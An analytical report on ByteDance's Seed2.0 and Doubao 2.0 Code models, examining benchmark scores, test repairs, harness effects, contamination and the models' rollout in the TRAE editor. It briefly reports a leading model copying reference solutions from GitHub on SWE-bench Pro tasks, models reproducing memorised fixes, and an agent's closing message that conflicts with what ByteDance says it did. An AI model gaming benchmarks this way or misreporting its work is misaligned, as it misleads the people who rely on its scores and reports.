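This protection, however, works only if the rival's developer published a score or ByteDance ran the rival's model well. *Vibe Coding* notes that Anthropic publishes a SWE-bench Verified score on the day it releases a model, while other laboratories largely do not. When a rival had no official score, the comparison relied entirely on ByteDance's own test.

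#### Removed and repaired tasks

ByteDance also changed the tests themselves. It repaired broken test environments and redirected software downloads to its own servers. It removed some tasks, including those whose reference solution failed their own tests, those that gave different results from run to run, and those that relied on an unreliable network connection.

These repairs are sensible, and they would not favour any model if every model were tested on the same reduced set. But a rival's official score normally comes from the full test, including the faulty tasks, so where ByteDance used an official score, its own model may have had an easier test. For example, if ByteDance had removed ten tasks from SWE-bench Verified that Seed2.0 Pro would have failed, the model's 76.5% would be equivalent to 75.0% on all 500. The figure of ten is hypothetical, because ByteDance doesn't say how many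 tasks it removed from SWE-bench Verified.

ByteDance names three tasks that it left out of Terminal-Bench 2.0 because of network restrictions and security concerns: extracting moves from a video, a task involving the mailing-list program Mailman, and installing Windows 3.11. If the full benchmark has 89 tasks, ByteDance used 86, and Seed2.0 Pro's score of 55.8% corresponds to 48 of them. Its score on all 89 would have been 53.9% if it had failed the three omitted tasks and 57.3% if it had solved them.

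The upper figure would put Seed2.0 Pro just above Gemini 3 Pro, and the lower one would leave it in fourth place. The order of those two models is uncertain anyway, because another table in the *Seed2.0 Model Card* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 54.2 on the same benchmark instead of 56.9, which would put it below Seed2.0 Pro.

#### The choice of harness

ByteDance writes that it adapted the Terminal-Bench tasks to its internal agent framework, but a note under the results reads "Using Terminus2". Both could be true if the internal framework managed the test machines and Terminus-2 controlled the model. The tool names and some of the folder names in the worked examples match those of OpenHands, an open-source harness, so OpenHands would be a reasonable starting point for anyone trying to reproduce the scores on the other benchmarks.

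The evidence conflicts on how much a harness matters. CAIS found that GPT models scored 4 to 25 points higher on SWE-bench Pro in Codex than in Terminus-2. Dan and colleagues ran three models with publicly available weights in three harnesses each, on a repaired version of the same benchmark. Two models' scores varied by less than 2 points across harnesses, and the third's varied by 7.5.

A likely explanation is that OpenAI trained its models to work with Codex's tools, whereas none of the harnesses in the other experiment came from the developer of the model being tested. The models in that experiment also scored around 90% or more, which left little room for differences. If the training explanation is right, the internal framework probably favours Seed2.0 Pro a little, because ByteDance could have trained the model in it. The rule of taking the higher score offsets this for rivals with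 good official results.

ByteDance's network restrictions may have lowered its own models' scores. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are more than 15% of the benchmark, a far bigger effect than that of anything in ByteDance's rules. A model with no access to GitHub could not have copied from it, but nobody has shown that the rivals' scores in the table include such copying.

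Overall, ByteDance seems to have treated its rivals fairly. The largest effect that outside figures confirm is on SWE-bench Pro, and it works against Seed2.0 Pro.

### A refactoring job from SWE-bench Pro

One of ByteDance's worked examples is a refactoring task, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. An agent moved code between two files in the web browser qutebrowser and left a reference to the new location in the old file. The task comes from SWE-bench Pro, so it also illustrates how that benchmark's grading works.

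Qutebrowser uses Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs, and Qt sometimes prints warnings that the browser's developers want to hide. The code for hiding them was in `log.py`, the general logging file, but belonged in `qtlog.py`. The agent had to move the function `hide_qt_warning` and the filter behind it without changing the filter's behavior. The filter hides any message that begins with a given phrase, ignoring leading spaces.

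A test that looks for the function in `qtlog.py` fails on the original code and passes once the function has been moved there correctly. The existing tests of ordinary logging should pass before and after the move. A careless agent could pass the new tests and still break the browser by forgetting that other files refer to the function in `log.py`.

At the end, 56 tests passed, 5 for the Qt file and 51 for the general logging file. The agent also confirmed that the old and new addresses led to the same function, and simulated how the browser's download code uses it. In total, it added 56 lines and removed 53.

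The agent worked carefully, but the job was easy because most of the 56 lines it added already existed. ByteDance doesn't report whether the patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests, which determine the score. The record also contains an editing error. The agent ends its closing message about qutebrowser by saying that python-decouple, the library from another worked example, is ready to use.

ByteDance chose this case as a showcase, so it can't indicate how often the model succeeds. Seed2.0 Pro's score of 46.9% on SWE-bench Pro is a better guide, and it means the model failed more than half of the benchmark's tasks.

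### Where these benchmarks stood in late 2026

On 23 February 2026, nine days after ByteDance launched Seed2.0, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had audited 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. One task is to improve the diagrams produced by the Python code checker pylint, but its tests require a new function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

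OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line fix for the Django login issue from memory after a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced other fixes in similar detail. OpenAI did not test any Seed model for this, so nobody knows how much of Seed2.0 Pro's 76.5% comes from memorized fixes.

Comparing scores on the two main benchmarks doesn't settle whether Seed2.0 Pro memorised old Python fixes. If a model had memorised many of them, its score should drop more than its rivals' scores on SWE-bench Pro, where answers were less likely to be in its training data. Seed2.0 Pro does have the largest drop of the five models, at 29.6 points, compared with 25.5 for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.5 would drop by 29.3 points using Anthropic's own SWE-bench Pro score, so the difference may come entirely from the choice of figures.

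By September 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97%, and the testing company Vals AI had archived the benchmark as saturated, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code. A model with that score fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged faulty. Some of those passes may come from good guesses about what the tests check. A more worrying explanation is that the model memorized the solutions, in which case its score would be a poor guide to how it handles a company's private code.

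OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation less than half a year later, in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken too. The best models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Seed2.0 Pro's 46.9% was already below its main rivals' scores in February, and by July it was more than 33 points behind the leader.

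In October, Dan and colleagues released a corrected version. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Their new procedure cuts the agent off from the internet, apart from its connection to the model, and grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the eleven systems they tested, which used the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. The public fixes are older than all of these models, so memorized fixes could still have raised the scores. Leading models now differ mainly on a "Hard" set of 51 tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

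Seed2.0 Pro's 46.9% can't be compared with these newer scores. Many of the repairs let correct patches pass that the old tests rejected, so the model would probably score higher on the new version, by an unknown amount. Newer benchmarks are also moving away from recycled GitHub issues. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, published in November, uses tasks that experts wrote for it and grades the results against those experts' criteria instead of tests from an old pull request.

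## Judging the Seed2.0 family on contest problems and whole programs

At launch, Seed2.0 Pro was among the best models at programming contests but was weak at building and upgrading whole programs. Among five leading models, it came second on the contest website Codeforces and last on both of the whole-program tests that ByteDance used. None of these scores is for Doubao 2.0 Code.

The scores below come from the *Seed2.0 Model Card*. Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, and the other scores are out of 100.

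| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | Seed2.0 Lite | GPT-5.2 High | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces (contests) | 3020 | 2233 | 3148 | 1701 | 1485 | 2726 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contests) | 87.8 | 81.7 | 87.7 | 84.8 | 64.0 | 90.7 |
| AetherCode (contests) | 60.6 | 41.5 | 73.8 | 31.6 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (building a library) | 27.9 | 24.6 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 39.9 | 34.2 |
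| SWE-Evo (upgrading a program) | 8.5 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 27.1 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| ArtifactsBench (visual, interactive programs) | 66.6 | 62.6 | 71.1 | 68.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |

### Contest problems

A contest problem is a short, precisely defined puzzle, such as computing the shortest route through a network of 200,000 cities within two seconds. The answer is a single program, often under 100 lines, that must produce the right output on hidden tests within limits on time and memory. The hard part is usually finding a fast enough method.

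Codeforces rates contestants much as chess federations rate players. If A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the standard formula gives A a chance of 1/(1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)) of finishing ahead. With ByteDance's estimated ratings, GPT-5.2 would finish ahead of Seed2.0 Pro in about 68% of contests, and Pro would finish ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in about 84%. ByteDance based its estimates on problems published between June and December 2025, and the models could not use tools.

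*CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark that ByteDance cites for its ratings, lets readers compare the models with people. In November 2024, a rating of 1603 put a human participant at the 90th percentile. Even Seed2.0 Mini scored higher, at 1644. Pro's 3020 is above the 3000 a person needs for the title of "legendary grandmaster".

LiveCodeBench collects problems from contest sites and records when each appeared, so researchers can leave out those a model may have seen in training. By early 2026 it no longer separated the best models well. Four of the five models in the table scored between 84.8 and 90.7, including Opus 4.5, which was far behind on Codeforces.

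*AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark aimed at premier programming competitions and developed with help from a team of expert contestants. The researchers work at ByteDance, but GPT-5.2 beat Seed2.0 Pro on it by 13 points.

ByteDance also tested models on five rounds of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which teams of three students share one computer for five hours. The rounds were the September 2025 World Finals in Baku and four regional contests in China that autumn. Each model received only the problem statement and an instruction to write C++. Pro solved 73.02% of the problems within eight attempts, well ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. ByteDance says this would have won gold in all five rounds. The percentage matches 46 of 63 problems, and 63 is a plausible total for five contests.

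### How eight attempts change a score

The ICPC result is a pass@8 score, so one success in eight attempts is enough. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a model has a 15% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.85<sup>8</sup>, or about 27%. A model that fails 85% of the time can therefore reach a pass@8 of about 73%.

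Some problems are much easier than others, so Pro's success rate on a single attempt could be very different from 15%. The average would be about 9% if Pro solved each of the 46 problems in exactly one of eight attempts, and 73% if it solved them in all eight. ByteDance does not give the single-attempt result.

Allowing eight attempts may also explain why Pro clearly beat GPT-5.2 here but trailed it on Codeforces and AetherCode. Pass@8 favors a model that tries different methods, because one lucky attempt is enough to solve a problem and further correct attempts don't raise the score.

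The comparison with human teams is fairer than it might seem, because they can also submit several programs for one problem, and the contest's judges tell them whether each is correct. A developer who asks an agent for a new feature usually has no such judge and would have to work out which of eight versions is right.

### Building a library from a description

In NL2Repo-Bench, an agent starts with an empty folder and a document describing a Python library. It has to design the library, write every file and make the result installable. The researchers then run the original project's tests, which the agent has never seen. The main score is the share of tests passed, averaged across libraries.

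*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance Seed and several other organisations, describes 104 such tasks. Annotators took a real library, used a program to list all its functions and classes, and wrote a description detailed enough for someone to rebuild it. The descriptions average about 18,800 tokens. The original projects range from 300 to 120,000 lines of code, and 32 have at least 4,000.

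Some agents stopped early because they wrongly judged the task complete. Others lost track of the overall design or wrote files that did not work together. In the first experiments, the best agents passed only about 40% of the tests on average.

Seed2.0 Pro scored 27.9, clearly worse than GPT-5.2's 49.3 and Opus 4.5's 43.2. Assuming the runs were independent, these gaps would be about 3.2 and 2.3 standard errors even if scores varied between tasks as widely as possible.

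The models rarely produced a complete library, though. The card has a second row, labelled "Pass@1", which appears to count libraries that passed every test. GPT-5.2 scored 8.0, Gemini 3 Pro 4.0, and Pro and both Claude models 3.0. These could be counts or percentages, but with 104 tasks the two are nearly the same. The Claude models completed no more libraries than Pro, but they got further on the unfinished ones, which would save a developer some work.

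### Upgrading a program to its next release

SWE-Evo is closer to the work of maintaining an established product. Its 48 tasks come from the release histories of seven open-source Python projects (Le, Pham and colleagues, *SWE-EVO*, 2025). An agent receives the code of one version and the release notes for the next, and has to make all the changes in the notes. The developers edited an average of about 21 files and 610 lines for each of these upgrades.

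An average of 874 tests check each upgrade, and about 81 of them fail on the old version. As in SWE-bench, an upgrade counts as resolved only if every test passes. Le and colleagues also define a more lenient score, the Fix Rate, as the share of initially failing tests the agent fixes. It falls to zero if the agent breaks any existing feature.

ByteDance's scores are consistent with the strict rule, because they match small whole numbers of tasks. Opus 4.5's 27.1 is 13 of 48, Sonnet 4.5's 16.7 is 8 of 48 and GPT-5.2's 12.5 is 6 of 48. Pro's 8.5 fits 4 of 47, and Lite's 10.6 fits 5 of 47, so ByteDance may have dropped a task for its own models. Lite's lead over Pro would then be a single task, which is very weak evidence that Lite is better.

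Seed2.0 Pro's last place is also less certain than it looks. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 8.9 fits 4 successes in 45 tasks, the same number as Seed2.0 Pro. Only Opus 4.5 is clearly ahead of Seed2.0 Pro, by about 2.4 standard errors. Sonnet 4.5 leads it by about 1.2. GPT-5.2's lead in this table is smaller, but Le and colleagues measured that model at 22.92%, or 11 of 48 tasks. ByteDance did not use that result because its rule of taking a rival's higher score excludes results from outside researchers.

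ByteDance gives two conflicting accounts of this result. In the card's introduction, it admits that it trails Claude in coding and cites SWE-Evo as an example. In the results section, however, it praises Pro's "distinctive gains on SWE-Evo, pointing to robust evolutionary code improvement". The gains could be relative to the older Seed1.8, but the table has no SWE-Evo score for that model. The introduction is the more useful account for anyone choosing a model.

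### Web pages and human ratings

ArtifactsBench may be closer to the frontend work that ByteDance's customers request most. A model writes a small visual program, such as a web page or simple game, and an AI judge grades screenshots against a checklist. Seed2.0 Pro scored 66.6, just behind Opus 4.5 and well ahead of Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Human evaluators were less impressed. On its Seed2.0 product page, ByteDance later added a human rating of vibe coding.

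| Model | Human rating of vibe coding | ArtifactsBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 57.4% | not listed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.9% | 52.5 |
| Seed2.0 Lite, April version | 49.4% | not listed |
| Seed2.0 Lite, February version | 48.7% | 62.6 |
| Seed2.0 Pro, February version | 48.4% | 66.6 |

ByteDance does not say whether the percentage is an average mark or a share of comparisons won. Either way, the human evaluators put Gemini 3 Flash 8.5 points ahead of Pro, while the AI judge put it 14.1 points behind. The two tests may have used different kinds of program, or Pro's pages may look good in screenshots but be less satisfying to use. A team choosing a model for web development should probably give more weight to the human rating, and even more to a trial on its own pages.

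One result on the same page suggests that Pro is not bad at every long task. On PaperBench, in which an agent reproduces AI research by writing the code and running the experiments, Pro scored 53.8%, against 49.1% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 33.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. AI judges often grade this benchmark too, so a project can earn credit for sensible parts even if the whole does not run.

### Two successful runs

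ByteDance gives an example of each kind of whole-program work. The example for building is python-decouple, a library for reading settings. In 37 rounds, the agent created 11 files, including a 323-line main module that reads settings from environment variables, two kinds of settings file and Docker secrets. According to the card, 17 of the 22 tests the agent wrote passed on the first run. After making repairs, the agent installed the finished package and ran an example.

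This was a small job for the benchmark, which excludes projects under 300 lines. The library is also public and popular, so the model may have seen its code in training. ByteDance does not report how the agent's version did on the original project's tests.

The other example illustrates long work much better. It involves DVC, a program that tracks versions of data files and machine-learning models. The release notes listed at least six changes, the largest of which was a new option, `--all-commits`, that makes a command act on every saved version of a project instead of only the current one. The agent had to add the option to several commands, pass it down through the code that carries them out, and change the code that steps through a project's history. ByteDance says the whole upgrade took 79 turns, but its figures for the individual stages, including "50+" for this option alone, add up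 to about 96.

Another change was meant to load the file-copying library speedcopy only on versions of Windows newer than Windows 7. The agent's condition accepts version 6.1 and above, but version 6.1 is Windows 7, so the code would still load the library on the system the developers wanted to exclude. ByteDance calls the agent's version check "robust". The agent edited the same file again later and may have fixed the mistake then. The benchmark's tests almost certainly run on Linux, where Python would skip this code, so the agent could get a perfect score even with the error.

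The agent's and ByteDance's accounts also conflict over PyDrive2, a library that DVC uses to reach Google Drive. In its closing message, the agent says it raised the minimum version from 1.4.8 to 1.6.3, but ByteDance writes in the accompanying text that the existing requirement was sufficient and that the agent sensibly left it alone. The card shows the agent checking help messages and one small function at the end, and ByteDance mentions repeated test runs but gives no result from the hidden tests. This upgrade may not have been one of Pro's four apparent successes on the benchmark.

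A hand-picked success proves that a model can do something at least once. This is useful to know, because an agent that lost track of its task after 20 steps could not have made most of these changes. But a model with a 5% chance of success on each of 48 independent tasks would still have a 91% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>48</sup>) of producing at least one success to show.

### Why contest skill did not carry over

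Scoring partly explains the gap between Pro's contest and upgrade results. Allowing eight attempts at each contest problem raises a model's score, while counting an entire upgrade as failed if one test fails lowers it. But scoring cannot explain why Claude Opus 4.5, which is about 1,300 points below Pro on Codeforces, resolved about three times as many upgrades.

Small errors also accumulate. Suppose an upgrade consists of nine separate fixes, each as hard as a typical task from SWE-bench Verified, where Pro's success rate was 76.5%. The chance of getting all nine right is 0.765<sup>9</sup>, or 9.0%, close to Pro's score. Nine was chosen to fit Pro, so a better test is how well the same number predicts the other models' scores.

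| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Predicted chance of nine fixes in a row | Actual SWE-Evo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 76.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.2 High | 80.0 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2 | 9.7 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 14.8 | 27.1 |

On ByteDance's figures, Pro did about as well on upgrades as its success with single bugs would suggest. Opus 4.5 did much better, resolving 13 tasks instead of the predicted seven. GPT-5.2 would also beat its prediction if Le and colleagues' figure is used. These predictions are rough, because real releases vary in size and their changes affect one another. Still, the comparison suggests that Pro had no special weakness in long upgrades and that Opus 4.5 had a special strength. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reaches a compatible conclusion from GPT-5's results: success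 on isolated issues does not show that a model can plan over a long job or preserve earlier behavior.

Pro's trouble with building libraries might come partly from difficulty keeping track of long texts. On one version of Graphwalks, where a model follows connections through a large network written out in its prompt, Pro scored 68.9, the lowest of the five large models. The five ranked in the same order on NL2Repo-Bench. The pattern doesn't hold for smaller models, however. Lite beat Pro by 13.6 points on Graphwalks but was slightly worse at building libraries. ByteDance acknowledges gaps on such tests but says they have "limited impact on real-world user experience", which seems too optimistic for long coding jobs.

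Training is the most likely reason the models do better on contest problems than on whole programs, although ByteDance has not published enough to confirm it. Contest problems suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check an answer in seconds and the model can try again thousands of times. A single attempt at a whole program may take hours, and a failed attempt gives little indication of which of several hundred steps went wrong. The difference between Lite and the larger model, Pro, fits this explanation. Their Codeforces ratings imply that Pro would beat Lite in about 99% of contests, but Pro scored only 3.3 points higher on NL2Repo-Bench, which tests building whole programs.

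### How far newer models have closed the gap

By late 2026, the best models could build small and medium-sized programs from scratch quite reliably. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) reports NL2Repo-Bench scores of 75.3 for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8 for GPT-5.6-sol. Some other scores are surprisingly low, such as GPT-5.5's 45.1, which is below the score ByteDance reported for the older GPT-5.2. The later experiments used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, which may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

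A stricter test, *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October. It gives an agent written descriptions of 17 open-source programs in six programming languages. The agent has two hours to rebuild each program without access to code-hosting sites or the hidden tests, and it gets credit only if every test passes. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of the 17 programs in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14 in OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. GPT-6 Astra came close on the two programs it failed in Codex, passing 505 of 507 tests on one and 308 of 320 on the other.

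The harness still made a difference. GPT-6 Astra completed only 12 programs in OpenCode, and Opus 5.5 only 11 in Claude Code. Each system had one run per program, so part of the difference could be luck. The programs also include 11 well-known projects, chosen deliberately. Models have very likely seen their code, so results on private software would probably be lower.

ByteDance's newer Seed2.1 Turbo, run in the OpenCode harness, completed only one program and tied for last among the 18 combinations of model and harness. All but one of the combinations completed that program, a small Python library for signing data. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed seven programs in the same harness at about half the cost, so price does not explain the result. Yang and colleagues did not test Seed2.1 Pro, which may be stronger.

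Seed 2.1 Turbo failed 16 of its 17 runs. In six of them, the agent stopped without submitting anything. In the other ten, it submitted a program that passed between 74% and 95% of the hidden tests. If the benchmark averaged the share of tests passed, as NL2Repo-Bench does, the 17 runs would score about 57 instead of 5.9. A developer willing to finish the work could get real use out of many of the submitted programs.

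## How ByteDance put the model into TRAE and the Doubao app

Developers in mainland China could use Doubao 2.0 Code for free in TRAE, where it was apparently the default model. TRAE's international edition probably did not include it. ByteDance's launch post also mentions the Doubao app, but the model users could select there was Seed2.0 Pro.

### TRAE's two modes

ByteDance built TRAE on Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free code editor, so many developers already know its layout and can use many of the same extensions. By late 2025, TRAE's international edition offered two ways of working, according to its changelog.

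In IDE (integrated development environment) mode, the developer works mainly in the code. TRAE predicts the next edit, and the developer presses Tab to accept it. The developer can also ask an agent for a larger change, and normally confirms the agent's edits before they take effect.

SOLO mode lets an agent do more of the work, and it has two agents built in. SOLO Coder is for complex programming projects and can write a plan before changing anything. SOLO Builder makes a new application from a description, starting with a requirements document and ending with a published site. Developers can run several tasks at once.

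An agent with this much freedom can do damage, such as deleting the wrong folder, so TRAE lets developers choose how commands run. They can start every command themselves, allow only commands on an approved list, block only those on a forbidden list, or let everything run. TRAE also warns them about high-risk commands. Anyone trying an unfamiliar model would be wise to start with the first setting.

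The editor also limits how much of a model's capacity developers can use. In the international edition, a setting called Max mode allowed up to 200 rounds of tool calls and, for most models, a context window of up to 200,000 tokens. Doubao 2.0 Code's window is about 256,000 tokens, but developers may get less than that in an editor.

TRAE already had a large audience when ByteDance released the model. DoNews' Chinese technology column *实测新版TRAE* (2026) cites TRAE's annual report for 2025, which lists more than 6 million registered users and 1.6 million monthly users. Only about 6,000 people, or one registered user in a thousand, wrote code with it on more than 200 days that year.

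### The Chinese and international editions

The two editions have offered different models from the beginning. ByteDance released the international edition in January 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Chinese edition followed on 3 March with ByteDance's own Doubao-1.5-Pro and two DeepSeek models, as TechNode (2025) reported.

In November 2025, ByteDance removed Claude from TRAE's international edition but kept GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1. GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025) links the removal to a possible tightening of Anthropic's terms. The removal shows why an editor's owner would benefit from having its own coding model, but it can't fully explain Doubao 2.0 Code, which ByteDance put in the edition that had launched without Claude.

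*TRAE*, an entry in an independent catalogue of coding subscriptions, lists Doubao 2.0 Code as built into the Chinese edition from launch, free to use, and the default in both IDE and SOLO mode. The catalogue takes its information from vendors' websites. A second source supports the claim that the model was built in, but only this entry supports the claim that it was the default.

By about June 2026, TRAE's Chinese edition had 15 built-in models. ByteDance made three of them: Doubao 2.0 Code, its predecessor Doubao-Seed-Code, and the general model Doubao-Seed-1.8. The other twelve came from five Chinese rivals.

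| Developer | Models beside Doubao 2.0 Code in the Chinese edition, about June 2026 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | M3, M2.7 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.1, GLM-5V-Turbo, GLM-5 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, V4-Flash |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.7-Code, K2.6, K2.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Plus, Qwen3.6-Plus |

Some of these rivals probably arrived after February, so there would have been fewer to choose from at launch. The default matters more with a list this long, because many people never change it. The list also lets developers compare models easily by giving two of them the same bug in the same harness.

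The evidence about the international edition comes mainly from the ChinaTalk exchange in which a user could not find the model. A reply pointed out that ByteDance had updated the model list in its Chinese documentation but not in the international one, and called this an "[o]dd way to roll out a product". The user's remark that their copy "just had western models" is a little surprising, because the international edition had offered Kimi and DeepSeek three months earlier. Still, the documentation supports the main point that the international edition lacked the new model. The changelog confirms that developers could add other models to that edition with their own API keys.

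#### Queues on the free plan

Free users could face long waits. ByteDance had promised to open SOLO mode to all users of the Chinese edition by 25 December 2025, but postponed it, citing "resource coordination". AI Insight Log's *Trae China SOLO Goes Free* describes long queues for both GLM-4.7 and Doubao-Seed-Code after an update unlocked the mode. These delays came before Doubao 2.0 Code existed, so they reflect ByteDance's computing capacity more than the model.

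In mid-2026, the free plan allowed two cloud tasks at a time, and these could still queue at busy hours. Paid plans included passes to skip the queue, from 100 passes for 59 yuan a month for new users to unlimited passes for 1,399 yuan. Developers who ran only occasional tasks had little reason to pay, though the free plan might have frustrated those who relied on SOLO all day.

The international edition used a different system. In February 2026 it moved to memberships costing $3 to $100 a month, with token-based allowances, according to Amplifying's catalogue entry *Trae / Trae Agent*.

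### From a screenshot to a web page

ByteDance's launch post illustrates Seed2.0's abilities with a biology experiment rather than a programming job in TRAE. The following example is therefore hypothetical, based on the features in TRAE's changelog.

For example, a developer with a screenshot of a shop's product page can open SOLO Builder, attach the image, and ask for a functional page with the same layout that also works on a phone.

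| Stage | What the model does | What TRAE does |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Interprets the image and the instruction | Sends both to the model |
| Plan | Writes the requirements and a list of tasks | Displays them for the developer to edit |
| Code | Writes the HTML, CSS and JavaScript | Saves the files and displays the changes |
| Preview | Waits for a result | Opens the page and records any error messages |
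| Repair | Finds the cause of an error and rewrites the code | Applies the edit and reloads the page |
| Release | Requests publication, if the developer wants it | Puts the page online and creates a link |

Most of the skill specific to this job is needed at the beginning, when the model has to recognise that a row of words is a menu, that four similar boxes are a repeating product card, and that the gaps between them follow a pattern. It must also guess what the screenshot doesn't show, such as what happens when someone clicks "Buy" or how four columns should fit on a narrow screen. The developer can correct these guesses in the requirements document before the model writes any code.

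The repair stage works well for faults that produce an error message and badly for visual faults that don't. If the JavaScript refers to a button that does not exist, the browser produces an error message, TRAE captures it, and the model can fix the code. If the menu overlaps the shop's logo, the browser reports no error because the code is valid, so someone has to look at the page. The developer can then describe the problem, select the faulty element in the preview, or send the model a new screenshot.

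Doubao 2.0 Code can do this work only because it accepts images as well as text, as its predecessor does. Volcengine's *手搓代码成过去式?* (2025) promotes the older model as the first Chinese programming model with visual understanding, able to work even from hand-drawn sketches.

In *How Doubao-Seed-2.0 Redefines Native Multimodal Agents and Coding*, PaperAgent describes giving the newer model a very similar task, using a screenshot of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The model reproduced the layout accurately, including the navigation bar, a rotating panel and the comment sections. PaperAgent presents this as a test of Doubao 2.0 Code, though the captions mention only "Seed 2.0", and does not say how many attempts the result took or whether the page's controls worked.

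### Coding in the Doubao app

ByteDance did not specify in its launch post whether the app also sent programming questions to Doubao 2.0 Code without telling the user. The simpler reading is that ByteDance put Pro in the app and the Code model in TRAE.

Pro could write code in a conversation, but this is much less useful than what an editor offers. A chat assistant can use only the code that the user pastes into it. That is often enough for a 20-line script, but to fix a bug in a project of several hundred files, the user would have to find the relevant code, paste it in, copy the answer back and run the tests.

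ByteDance later added some of the missing steps. In June 2026, 新浪网's *字节豆包AI助手全面升级 推出智能任务模式并调整专家与快速模式* (2026) reported that the app had widely introduced a "task mode", in which an agent plans a job, uses tools and delivers a finished product. One of the mode's main features was making web pages for people who don't write code, and it could also produce slides. The mode overlaps with SOLO Builder, but a user who wants one page for an event has different needs from a developer who will maintain the code for years.

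ByteDance also planned a professional edition of Doubao that would include software development, data analysis and scientific research, and offer some free use. 字母榜's *拿“Codex”当馅儿，豆包才值钱* (2026), a commentary on the plan, argued that ByteDance already had the necessary parts, including TRAE for programming and Lark for office work, but had not yet shown that it could connect them.

### What developers asked coding agents to do

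Turning a screenshot into a web page is close to what developers most often ask coding agents to do, since frontend work and bug fixing dominate ByteDance's data on these agents. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* takes these data from "trajectories", records of whole sessions between a developer and an agent. The frontend requests were about page layout, styling and the behavior of controls.

Because frontend work is popular, the team suggests that model development prioritize JavaScript and TypeScript, reasoning about CSS layouts, and knowledge of particular frameworks. The team also concludes that a model needs to trace error messages to their causes and work out what values a program held when it failed, since bug fixes are common.

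Developers used Vue far more than React in these sessions, and Vue shows why a model needs to know the framework it is writing for. In Vue 3, a script can store a changing number in an object called a ref. The script must then read the number as `count.value`, while the page's template uses plain `count`. If a model writes `if (count > 5)` in the script, JavaScript compares the object with 5, the condition is never true, and no error message appears. React has no such rule, so a model that learned mostly from React code could easily make this mistake.

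These are sensible priorities, but they are recommendations. ByteDance does not say that it trained Doubao 2.0 Code according to them. The data also have several limits as a guide to what developers need:

- The card counts requests, not finished jobs. Suppose a frontend job takes six requests, because the developer keeps adjusting colours and spacing, and a backend job takes two. A developer who did equal numbers of both would send 75% of their requests about the frontend. ByteDance itself suggests that quick visual feedback encourages frequent requests.
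- Developers tend to ask for what they expect an agent to do well. The team acknowledges that frontend tasks may be more accessible to AI, so a low number of server requests could reflect the weakness of older models as much as a lack of demand.
- The card does not give the number of developers, the dates or the product they used. The sessions could come from TRAE, from other editors connected to Volcano Engine, or from both.
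- The sessions reflect Chinese developers' habits, so a team elsewhere that works in React should not assume that ByteDance gave its framework the same attention as Vue.

ByteDance has not published the results of its "Trae In-House Bench", which could have shown whether the Code model met these needs. It may have withheld them because the tasks came from confidential projects, or because publication would have made the test easier to train for. The closest substitute it has released is the human rating of vibe coding on its product page, but that covers Seed2.0 Pro and Lite, not Doubao 2.0 Code.

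### How developers received the model

Few named developers have published detailed accounts of Doubao 2.0 Code, and the fullest, from PaperAgent, is very favourable. Besides the Moltbook page, PaperAgent describes two larger projects. In one, the model designed a "lobster-themed" computer desktop with animated icons and working settings windows. In the other, it planned and built a virtual town inhabited by AI agents, including the map, the characters' behaviour, server data storage and the browser display. It kept track of earlier changes as the user asked for more.

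PaperAgent also used the model to revise research papers, for example by adding recent references to a draft. The results may have depended heavily on the set-up around the model, which included 85 "skills", or packages of instructions and tools for particular jobs. A developer using the model without them might get a worse result.

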